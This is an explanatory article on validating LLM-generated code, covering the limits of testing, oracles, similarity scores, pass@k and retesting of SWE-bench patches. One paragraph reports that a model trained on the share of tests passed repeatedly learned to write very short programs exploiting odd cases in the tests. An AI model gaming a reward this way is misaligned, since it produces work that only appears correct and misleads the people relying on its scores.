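# Validating code written by language models: correctness metrics and the limits of black-box debugging

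## What does it mean for generated code to be correct, and why can testing not settle it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs from a request in ordinary language. Validating such a program means establishing that it does what the requester asked for. Programmers have always done much of this by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Researchers score the models in the same way, using benchmarks, which are collections of programming problems with a few tests for each. Testing takes little effort and finds many faults, but a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

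HumanEval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short problems in the programming language Python. Problem 58 asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reproduced ChatGPT's answer. With the names shortened, the body of the function has three lines:

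```python
shared = list(set(a).intersection(set(b)))
shared.sort()
return list(set(shared))
```

The first line collects the shared elements and the second sorts them, which already gives the correct answer. The third line converts the list to a set and back to a list, although there are no duplicates to remove. Python sets don't guarantee the order of their elements, so this conversion can undo the sorting. The function still passed HumanEval's tests for the problem, and only EvalPlus, a tool that Liu and colleagues built to generate many more test inputs, exposed the fault.

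The function passed by accident, because of how Python stores small numbers in a set. On the poster for the paper, Liu and colleagues show it correctly returning [2, 3] for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], but returning [8, 1, 6], which is out of order, when both lists are [6, 8, 1]. Booth (2008) explained the mechanism in *Ordering python sets*, a post to a Python mailing list. A small set starts with eight slots, and a whole number goes into the slot given by its remainder on division by 8. So 2 and 3 go into slots 2 and 3 and come out in order, while 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out ahead of 1 and 6. A comment on Python's bug tracker warns programmers that small numbers in a set often look sorted even though nothing has sorted them.

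### Intention, specification, tests, program

A specification states what a program must do, but it may capture only part of what the requester wants. A test suite is a finite set of inputs, each with a check on the program's behaviour. Mismatches can arise between the requester's intent and the specification, between the specification and the tests, and between the tests and the program.

The one-line English specification of problem 58 leaves open whether the order should be ascending or descending, whether 1 counts as the same element as 1.0, and what should happen when the lists mix numbers with words, which Python cannot put in order. Liu and colleagues found similar vagueness in several benchmarks, whose descriptions often omit which inputs are permitted or how the function should handle errors. Two models can then write different programs that each follow a reasonable reading of the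 description. A specification can also be clear but differ from what its writer wanted. Someone who wanted the shared elements in their original order but carelessly wrote "sorted" will get a sorted list, and no test that follows the specification will reveal the mistake.

When tests fail to match a specification, it is usually because they leave out cases. HumanEval's tests for problem 58, for example, include no numbers that would expose the fault. A test can also require a detail that the specification leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. One way to estimate how well a suite detects faults is mutation testing, in which a tester plants small faults in a program and counts the share that the suite detects.

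A test run reveals only the gap between the tests and the program, and even that result can be misleading. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, describe a case from early research on automatic repair, where tools search for a patch (a change to existing code) that makes failing tests pass. In one set-up, the program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP language, and the patched interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed.

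Functional correctness depends only on the specification and the program. A program P is functionally correct if the specification allows the output P(x) for every permitted input x. A false acceptance occurs when a wrong program passes a check, as ChatGPT's function did, and a false rejection occurs when a correct program fails one.

Every test also needs a test oracle, which decides whether the observed output is right. The oracle may be an expected value written into the test, a person, another model, or a reference solution, a human-written program that the benchmark treats as correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) measure oracles against an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They note that, in general, an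 oracle cannot be both.

Their definitions apply to single observed behaviours, and a program can be wrong even when every verdict on it is right. In problem 58, the expected outputs that Liu and colleagues show from the original tests are correct. The tests accepted a wrong program because they did not include the inputs on which it fails.

### What a finite number of tests can establish

Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit, in a machine at his university, that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because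 nobody knew beforehand which ones would come up.

Testing every input is even less feasible for the function in problem 58 than for the multiplier, because its lists can be any length and so it has infinitely many possible inputs. Even if each list had to contain exactly three integers between 0 and 255, there would be 2⁴⁸ pairs of lists, and a computer running a million tests a second would take about nine years to try them all.

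The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception to the maxim. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. For a function of a single byte, this takes 256 tests, provided the oracle is right and the function always returns the same output for the same input. Few of the programs people ask models to write have so few inputs.

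Random tests can still support a claim about the probability of failure. If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, then n tests drawn at random from those inputs will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n pass, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

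For n = 10, roughly the average number of tests per problem in HumanEval, the bound is 30%. The approximation is loose for so few tests, and the exact figure is 26%, so a program that passes all ten could still fail a quarter of the time. A thousand passes with no failures lower the bound to 0.3%. To claim at the same confidence that a program fails no more than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million random tests with no failures.

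Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The first question applies directly to software testing, because a failure that the oracle misses is recorded as a pass.

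Engineers have sometimes made the effort to meet the rule's conditions. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that was to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design requirement was at most one failure in a thousand demands, and to show this with 99% confidence, the system had to handle 4,603 demands without failure. The parties agreed that the emergencies produced by the utility company's simulator were statistically representative of real ones, and that they could tell in each case whether the system had responded correctly. The calculation also assumes that the demands are independent, which Littlewood and Wright call an idealisation, though a reasonable one for events so far apart in time.

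Hand-picked tests lack these assurances. Their author chose them because they were easy to work out on paper or looked tricky, rather than sampling them from actual use. They also tend to resemble one another, so ten tests on short lists of small numbers may reveal little more than one would. Problem 58 also shows that a program's failure rate depends on the population of inputs. The function never fails if the few shared elements always lie between 0 and 7, but it fails most of the time if there are three of them scattered over a wide range, because only one of their six possible output orders is sorted.

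Hand-picked tests are still useful. A tester who knows how Python stores sets could expose the fault on the first try, while random tests on small numbers might never expose it. But the number of hand-picked tests a program passes has no statistical meaning, so passing ten of them does not justify even the weak claim that the program fails less than 30% of the time.

No tool that examines program text can decide correctness for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For any program Q, we can write a new program that first runs Q and then solves problem 58 correctly. The new program meets the specification if and only if Q eventually stops. A tool that could always judge correctness on problem 58 could therefore determine whether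 any program Q stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can give the right verdict on every program. It still allows tools that sometimes answer "don't know" and proofs about particular programs, so it doesn't mean, as people sometimes think, that nobody can prove software correct. For example, if the last line of ChatGPT's function returned the sorted list without converting it to a set, a proof that the function is correct for ordinary lists of whole numbers would take a few sentences.

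### The oracle problem

Even with unlimited test inputs, someone or something would have to supply the correct outputs. Barr and colleagues trace the term for this source, "test oracle", to work by William Howden in 1978. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Many programs are non-testable in this sense because people wrote them to find an answer they did not already have.

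Research on automatically generating test inputs is about as old as research on automatically judging the outputs, but it has advanced much further. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on oracles, the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. In 317 of them, the oracle comes from a formal specification, and in 245 it comes from some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 rely on faults that are obvious without a specification, such as crashes. The remaining 56 deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle and the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program is for.

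Answers to Problem 58 are easy to check automatically. Looking for crashes would miss the fault, since the faulty function returns a plausible list. But a few lines of code can check that the output is in ascending order, has no repeats, and contains exactly the elements found in both input lists. With that check, a computer could try thousands of random pairs of lists and find the fault almost at once. It is hard to imagine a similar check for a request to make a web page less cluttered.

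Where a reference solution exists, testers can use differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and looking for different outputs. The verdicts are only as reliable as the reference. Liu and colleagues found faults in several of HumanEval's own solutions, including a function that checks whether a date is valid. Python groups "and" before "or", and the function lacked the brackets needed to override this, so a condition meant to reject the 31st in months with thirty days rejected it in every month, including 31 December 1999. A correct solution from a model would disagree with the reference on that date and appear wrong.

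Two correct programs can produce different outputs. Wu and colleagues point out that the specification may permit both outputs, or may not cover the inputs on which the programs differ. They add that running more tests samples more of a program's behaviour but does not by itself confirm that the expected results are right.

### What changes when the author is a language model

The arguments so far apply to any program, whether a person or a model wrote it. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they had been given but failed others. However, several things change when the code comes from a model.

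Often the only specification is a few sentences typed into a chat window. Part of a programmer's job has always been to turn vague requests into definite ones, if necessary by asking what they mean. A model can also generate clarifying questions, but it can instead fill every gap with a guess and return finished code that doesn't show where the guesses are.

The same request can also yield a different program each time, so users and researchers draw many samples and keep one that passes. This makes a pass weaker evidence of correctness. By the formula above, a program that fails on 26% of inputs has a one-in-twenty chance of passing ten random tests, so on average five of a hundred such programs will pass. Littlewood and Wright noticed the same effect with their reactor software, which would eventually have passed the 4,603-demand test with its faults still present if the engineers had kept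 repeating it. Wu and colleagues observe that more candidates give a selector more chances to find a valid fix, but also more chances to pick a faulty patch that passes an incomplete check.

If a colleague had written the last line of that function, we could ask why it was there, and they might well spot the mistake while answering. We can ask a model too, and it will answer fluently, but its answer is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the line. Wu and colleagues warn that if a model misread the request when it wrote the code, its tests may rest on the same misreading, and then the code and tests will agree.

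These problems get worse as the amount of code grows. Dijkstra pointed out that if each component of a program is right with probability p, a program of N components is right with probability of roughly pᴺ. At 99% per component, a program of a hundred components has about a 37% chance of being entirely right, and one of a thousand has less than one chance in twenty thousand. The formula assumes that faults are independent, which they seldom are, but it is clear enough that larger programs are less likely to be entirely right. Generated code takes little effort to produce, which raises N and leaves less human attention for each component.

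Dijkstra argued that we can only sample a mechanism's behaviour as long as we treat it as a black box, so we should reason from its structure instead. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes studying the inside of the mechanism until we can say that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well.

For generated code, "black box" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Black-box testing of a program means judging it by its inputs and outputs alone, without using its text. Black-box access to a model means being able to send it inputs and read its outputs, but not to inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity. Someone who gets a function from a commercial chatbot usually has only black-box access to the model, but has the function's full text. That person can read the three lines of ChatGPT's answer, see that the last one can undo the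 second, and prove the corrected version right, but cannot tell from the text why the model wrote the last line.

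## What do the standard scores for generated code measure?

Researchers comparing models have thousands of programs to judge, too many to check by reading, so they want one number per model. They first borrowed scores from machine translation that measure how closely a program's text resembles a reference solution. Most now run the programs instead and report how often they pass tests.

### Resemblance to a reference solution

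The crudest measure of resemblance is exact match, the share of generated programs that are identical to the reference. It misses most correct programs. In *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024), 66.5% of the programs GPT-4 wrote for HumanEval passed the tests, but only 5.5% matched the reference exactly.

BLEU, a score that translation researchers published in 2002, gives credit for partial matches. It splits both texts into tokens (words, numbers and symbols) and compares runs of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference, and no run earns credit more often than the reference contains it. The score runs from 0 to 1:

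BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. It is below 1 when the candidate is shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise, so a model cannot score well by writing only a few tokens that are likely to match.

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Suppose the reference solution is this line:

```python
return [x + 1 for x in numbers]
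```

A near-copy with one wrong operator subtracts 1 instead:

```python
return [x - 1 for x in numbers]
```

A correct program could also use a loop:

```python
result = []
for x in numbers:
    result.append(x + 1)
return result
```

Leaving layout aside, the reference and the near-copy have 10 tokens each and the loop has 19, so neither candidate incurs a brevity penalty. The matches are as follows:

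| Length of run | Near-copy (wrong) | Loop (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 9 of 10 | 10 of 19 |
| 2 tokens | 7 of 9 | 5 of 18 |
| 3 tokens | 5 of 8 | 3 of 17 |
| 4 tokens | 3 of 7 | 1 of 16 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0.20 |

The near-copy gives a wrong answer for every list of whole numbers except the empty one, yet it scores more than three times as high as the loop.

*CodeBLEU* (2020) proposed a score that takes account of the structure of code. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

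CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df

BLEU_weight is BLEU with extra weight on the language's keywords, such as `for` and `return`, which usually count five times as much as other tokens. For Match_ast, a parser turns each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its constructs nest. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. Match_df does the same for data flow, the links that show which variable gets its value from which. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains that the calculation first renames the variables in order of appearance, so different variable names don't lower this score.

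None of this detects the wrong operator, because the near-copy has the same keywords and data flow as the reference. The syntax trees are also identical if they record that an arithmetic operation occurs but not which one. In that case, with a weight of 0.25 on each part, the near-copy's CodeBLEU is about 0.83, higher than its BLEU. The loop would reach only about 0.60 even with full marks for syntax and data flow. The weights also vary between papers. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses 0.25 for each part, but *Out of the BLEU* gives a formula with 0.4 on each of the two structural parts, which would raise the near-copy's score to 0.93. CodeBLEU scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the weights are the same.

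Embedding scores compare what tokens mean in context instead of matching the tokens themselves. CodeBERTScore, the best known for code, feeds the generated program and the reference program to CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. CodeBERT represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens. CodeBERTScore then pairs each generated token with the most similar reference token, and the average similarity is the precision. Pairing in the other direction gives the recall, and a single score combines the two. Renaming a variable should lower the score only slightly, because the surrounding tokens stay the same. But plus and minus signs also appear in similar surroundings, so swapping one for the other may lower the score only slightly too.

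### How well resemblance tracks correctness

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They calculated BLEU for all the programs their largest Codex model wrote for HumanEval. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped so heavily that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Weak tests cannot explain the wrong programs' high scores, because a program that fails a test the reference solution passes must behave differently from the reference.

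Chen and colleagues plotted the overlap for only four randomly chosen problems, but Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023) reported the same pattern in *VerilogEval* for Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They judged correctness by simulating each generated circuit alongside a reference design. In the two tasks they plotted, BLEU scores did not cleanly separate the working circuits from the faulty ones.

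Naik tested whether embeddings do better, using ten models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On MBPP, CodeGemma solved 49.4% of the problems and a version of Code Llama solved 2.7%, but their programs resembled the reference almost equally, with scores of 0.749 and 0.755.

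The same scores had a correlation of 0.72 with what Naik calls editing effort, the number of single-character changes that separate the generated program from the reference, adjusted for length. The scores might therefore have a more modest use, as estimates of how much typing a suggestion would save even if it needs correcting. The evidence for this use is weaker than the correlation suggests, because Naik did not time any programmers and the result mostly shows that two measures of similarity to the same text agree.

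Resemblance scores remain common. *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) lists BLEU, CodeBLEU and exact match among its metrics for code generation and calls its choice of metrics "fairly standard". But Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) say in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that researchers must not justify a metric solely by pointing to earlier papers that used it. They add that formatting affects both BLEU and exact match, and that code that doesn't run can still get a high BLEU score.

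Other recent work uses these scores to supplement tests. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* relies mainly on tests and adds CodeBLEU to measure how close a program is to the reference. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) does the same for translation between programming languages, and warns that CodeBLEU does not guarantee that two programs behave alike. Researchers also fall back on similarity scores where tests are hard to run. *In Line with Context* (2026) studies code completion inside existing projects. It uses exact match, BLEU and a count of character edits, on the grounds that such tasks differ too much from contest problems in structure and dependencies.

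In plagiarism detection, at least, resemblance is what the user wants to measure. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) tests CodeBLEU and similar scores for this purpose. One of them, CrystalBLEU, discards the most common token sequences before comparing programs, because shared boilerplate is not evidence of copying.

### Pass@k

Chen and colleagues argued that generated code should be judged the way programmers judge their own, by whether it runs correctly. Each problem in their benchmark, HumanEval, gives the model a function's first line and a description of what it should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests by the authors' count. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published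 exercises. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them and GPT-3, its general-purpose predecessor, solved none.

The score they reported is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a problem. Suppose that each sample passes with probability p, independently of the others. All k samples then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

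pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The difficulty is that nobody knows p. A researcher could draw k samples and record whether any of them passes, but a single yes or no per problem makes for a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples, 200 in their case, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. A benchmark's overall score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

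Another method is to put the observed pass rate c/n in place of p in the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, in the example. That would be the right answer if p were exactly 0.3, so we can't tell from a single case which method is better. We can tell by averaging over all the values that c might take.

If each sample has a probability p = 0.5 of passing, and n and k are both 2, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two samples yield no passes a quarter of the time, one pass half the time and two passes a quarter of the time. The tempting formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c is the number of passes, gives 0, 0.75 and 1 respectively, which averages 0.625. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

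Their formula is right on average for any n. All k samples in any particular group fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the fraction in the formula is an average over all such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ. The tempting formula amounts to drawing k times from the n samples, putting each one back. Drawing the same failure twice adds no new chance of success, so the estimate is too low on average. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall persists even when n is more than five times k. It also shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that used this formula could appear to improve its model just by drawing more samples.

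An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues showed that pass@k estimates for their circuits varied widely when n was small. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks in which 64% reported results from a single run without controlling for randomness.

### Who picks the passing program?

When k is greater than 1, pass@k measures how often a model succeeds if a perfect judge can pick a passing program from its k attempts, if there is one. The benchmark's own tests serve as the judge. A user who asks for a function usually has no such tests and would have to choose among the programs some other way.

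Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of sample matters using Codex-S, a version of Codex that they trained further on correct stand-alone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% when the team drew 100 samples and used the tests to select one that passed. Selecting the sample with the highest mean log-probability, meaning the one whose tokens the model assigned the highest probability on average, solved 44.5%. This closed only about a sixth of the gap between one sample and a perfect choice.

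Users can choose among generated programs much more successfully if their request comes with examples. APPS is a collection of contest and interview problems whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. On its introductory problems, a single Codex sample succeeded 4.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues then drew 1,000 samples per problem, kept only those that passed three sample cases, and picked from these. This raised the success rate to 22.8%, close to the 25.0% that a perfect choice among the thousand would have achieved. A program counted as correct if it passed the final tests.

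### Variety and reliability

A high k also favours models whose answers vary. Users can adjust this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most likely one. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At the higher setting, each program was less likely to be right, but a hundred of them covered more approaches, and only one had to work. Avagian (2026) argues in *Correctness evaluation of LLM-generated code* that optimising a model for pass@k with k above 1 encourages it to be inconsistent and may produce a model that is regularly wrong.

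Someone who runs a model unattended wants to know how likely it is to succeed every time. The probability that all k samples pass is pᵏ, which Baltes and colleagues write as pass^k. As k rises, pass^k falls and pass@k increases. The counting argument above gives the estimator C(c, k) / C(n, k) for pass^k. If three of ten samples pass and k = 3, the estimated chance is 0.71 that at least one of the k samples passes and 0.008 that all of them do.

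Two models with the same benchmark average can differ in how consistently they solve each problem. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 50%, but one always solves the same half of the problems and the other has an even chance on every problem at each attempt. Over ten attempts, the consistent model scores 50% whether one success is enough or all ten attempts must succeed. The erratic model scores 99.9% if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten must succeed.

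Laboratories still publish results for several attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. Neither number measures how often Astra would solve the same task four times in a row. If it had an 88% chance on every task, it would do so about 60% of the time. The true rate must be at least that high, because four successes in a row are more common when the chances vary between tasks but have the same average.

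### Partial credit

Pass@k treats a program that fails one test in a thousand the same as one that does not run. An alternative is to report the share of tests passed. "Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" reports this share alongside an all-or-nothing score, because early models solved so few APPS problems that the all-or-nothing results were hard to compare. Chen and colleagues chose not to report the share of tests passed.

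Avagian has revived the idea as Test Suite Accuracy, which estimates a program's reliability, defined as one minus its failure rate in use. The method groups the tests by the problem requirement they correspond to, calculates the share passed in each group, and takes a weighted sum of these shares. The weights are supposed to reflect how often each kind of input occurs.

Avagian used HumanEval+, an expanded version of HumanEval with more than 125,000 tests. He sorted each problem's tests into three to eight groups and ran five small models on the benchmark five times each. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder, scored 74.6% on pass@1 and 85.9% on Test Suite Accuracy, which gives partial credit. Its Test Suite Accuracy on a given problem varied between runs by 8.8 points on average, compared with 12.1 for pass@1, so fewer runs would give a precise result. For the three weakest models, Test Suite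 Accuracy varied more than pass@1.

Phi-3 scored slightly higher than Phi-2 on pass@1 (5.0% to 4.8%) but slightly lower on partial credit (12.9% to 13.3%), because Phi-2's failed programs more often passed some tests. Avagian draws no strong conclusion from this reversal, since the margins of error overlap almost entirely.

The choice of groups and weights matters far more. Avagian rescored the same programs with different groupings and weights, and with or without stopping at a group's first failure. Phi-2's score ranged from 4.8% to 14.4% and Qwen2.5-Coder's from 75.3% to 88.5%. For example, a function that should recognise prime numbers but always returns "no" is right for 83% of the whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the tester puts primes and non-primes in separate groups with equal weight, the function's score drops to 50%, which is still substantial credit for a function that ignores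 its input.

Partial credit for passing some of the tests becomes risky when a model is trained to maximise it. Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the share of tests passed as a reward in *CodeForge-MA*. Without a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, the model repeatedly learned to write very short programs that exploited odd cases in the automatically generated tests. They did not report whether an all-or-nothing reward would have prevented this.

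### Effort, cost and usefulness

A pass@100 score does not account for the computation needed to generate and run a hundred programs per problem. A program's speed affects pass@k only if the tests impose a time limit. With a three-second limit and 1,000 samples per problem, Chen and colleagues found a passing program for 3.2% of the hardest APPS problems. The figure rose to 5.9% when they included programs that gave no wrong answers but ran out of time on some tests.

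Baltes and colleagues say pass@k also leaves out qualities such as security, readability and maintainability. They add that HumanEval covers only short Python functions, whereas most professional programming means working with existing code spread over many files. In their view, researchers adopted both HumanEval and pass@k because they were convenient and looked plausible, and nobody has rigorously tested whether they measure what people think they do.

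Code that fails its tests can still be useful. Naik cites earlier research which found that such code may save a programmer time if correcting it takes less work than starting from scratch. For example, a program with one wrong operator may be quick to fix, provided that the programmer notices the error.

### What model releases report now

The main results reported for leading models no longer include HumanEval. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models in late 2026, lists two coding scores: 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, along with results on an earlier version of FrontierCode, a composite index and a set of its own database migration tasks.

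These benchmarks test coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in real open-source projects. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, people wrote the tasks and the checks from scratch, and the agent never sees the checks. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks, which are much longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists a 20-hour budget for each, and one task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another language.

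FrontierCode differs most from HumanEval, because passing the tests is only part of the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes it as a measure of whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that grading combines held-out tests, which are not used to produce the code, with a maintainer's list of criteria, such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions and avoids breaking existing behaviour. The score therefore covers some of the qualities that pass@k omits, but it relies on judgements about style and scope that other maintainers might not share.

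Reporting of repeated attempts and cost has improved in some places. The research group Epoch AI reports DeepSWE results as pass@1 averaged over four complete runs, and includes the pass@4 rate, a confidence interval, the average cost and the number of steps in the accompanying data. The tables companies publish with new models are less informative. OpenAI reports Astra's highest score at any effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering. In Anthropic's table, the FrontierCode result for Fable 5.2 comes from a very high setting and the one for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from a medium one. For FrontierCode, OpenAI also instructed Astra to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. It described these extra instructions as similar to part of what the model receives in Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, so the score may not hold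 for someone who sends Astra a request without them.

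## How often do tests accept wrong code?

A test-based score counts a program as correct if it passes all the tests. To find out how many of these programs are wrong, researchers write more tests and run the accepted programs on them. The share found to be wrong ranges from a few per cent to more than half, depending on the programs, the original tests and how thoroughly the researchers check. Wrong programs that also pass the new tests are still counted as correct.

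### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

Liu and colleagues conducted the founding study in 2023 by running EvalPlus on HumanEval. EvalPlus generates inputs in two stages because a language model is good at producing tricky inputs but too slow and expensive to produce thousands of them.

In the first stage, ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for inputs that probe difficult cases. Three such prompts gave about 30 inputs per problem. In the second stage, called type-aware mutation, a conventional program repeatedly picks an input from the pool, changes it slightly and adds the result to the pool. It raises or lowers a whole number by one, drops or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or replaces an item in a list. For example, it could change [6, 8, 1] to [6, 8, 1, 9]. Liu and colleagues ran this stage for up to an hour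 per problem, aiming for 1,000 more inputs.

Some of these inputs make no sense for the problem. A function that finds the nth prime number has no right answer for n = −3, and two correct programs may handle it differently. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts for 83 of the problems. These are assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, that define the valid inputs. EvalPlus discards any input that violates them and uses the rest for differential testing against the reference solution.

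The team rewrote and tested all the reference solutions and found that 18 of the originals, or 11%, were defective, including the faulty date check. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and the scores of almost all 26 models fell. With one answer per problem (pass@1), GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its answers that had passed the original tests was wrong. The largest relative fall for any model was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100.

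Scores fell unevenly enough to change the rankings. Phind-CodeLlama, an open-weight model, solved three fewer problems than ChatGPT on the original tests but six more on the new ones. Both gaps are small for a benchmark of 164 problems, so neither ranking is certain.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

HumanEval's functions stand alone, but coding agents mostly change existing projects, where the project's own developers write the tests. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The developers had already resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change that usually includes tests. The agent receives the issue and the project as it stood before the change, but not the developers' solution, known as the gold patch, or the tests that will judge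 its work. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

*StatePortal* (2026) defines the benchmark's two kinds of test by their results before and after the gold patch. A fail-to-pass test fails before the patch and passes after it, so it checks that an agent's patch makes the requested change. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks that the agent's patch leaves existing behaviour intact. An agent's patch must pass both kinds.

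*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how many wrong patches can pass when there are no fail-to-pass tests. The researchers asked three models to write 212 small changes that developers had already made to eight open-source C projects. They ran each project's test suite on the results where they could, and two PhD students inspected every patch. On FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video program, the patches from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all 56 suite runs. The inspectors judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passes were false acceptances. By the same reasoning, at least 64 of GPT-4o's 124 passes were false across the seven projects that had test suites.

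Chong and colleagues explain that developers often commit a fix without adding a test for it. The existing tests passed before the fix, so they also pass if a model does nothing, and eight of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches left the code unchanged. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two models are small, and each had a single attempt, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current agents are wrong. A better model would write fewer wrong patches, but the same test suites would be no better at detecting them.

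A patch that does nothing cannot pass a SWE-bench task, because every task has at least one test that fails on the original code. However, the developers wrote these tests to confirm their own solution and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes in someone else's.

### Retesting the accepted patches

Most retesting has used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 developers, who removed tasks with unsuitable tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three coding tools in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. One of these patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format, apparently in a way that the matching decoder could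 not read. Django already had a test for the decoder, but in a file that the benchmark did not run.

To find faults that no existing test would catch, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing to patches. It identifies functions that the agent's patch and the gold patch affect, then prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards any whose results vary between runs on the same version. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

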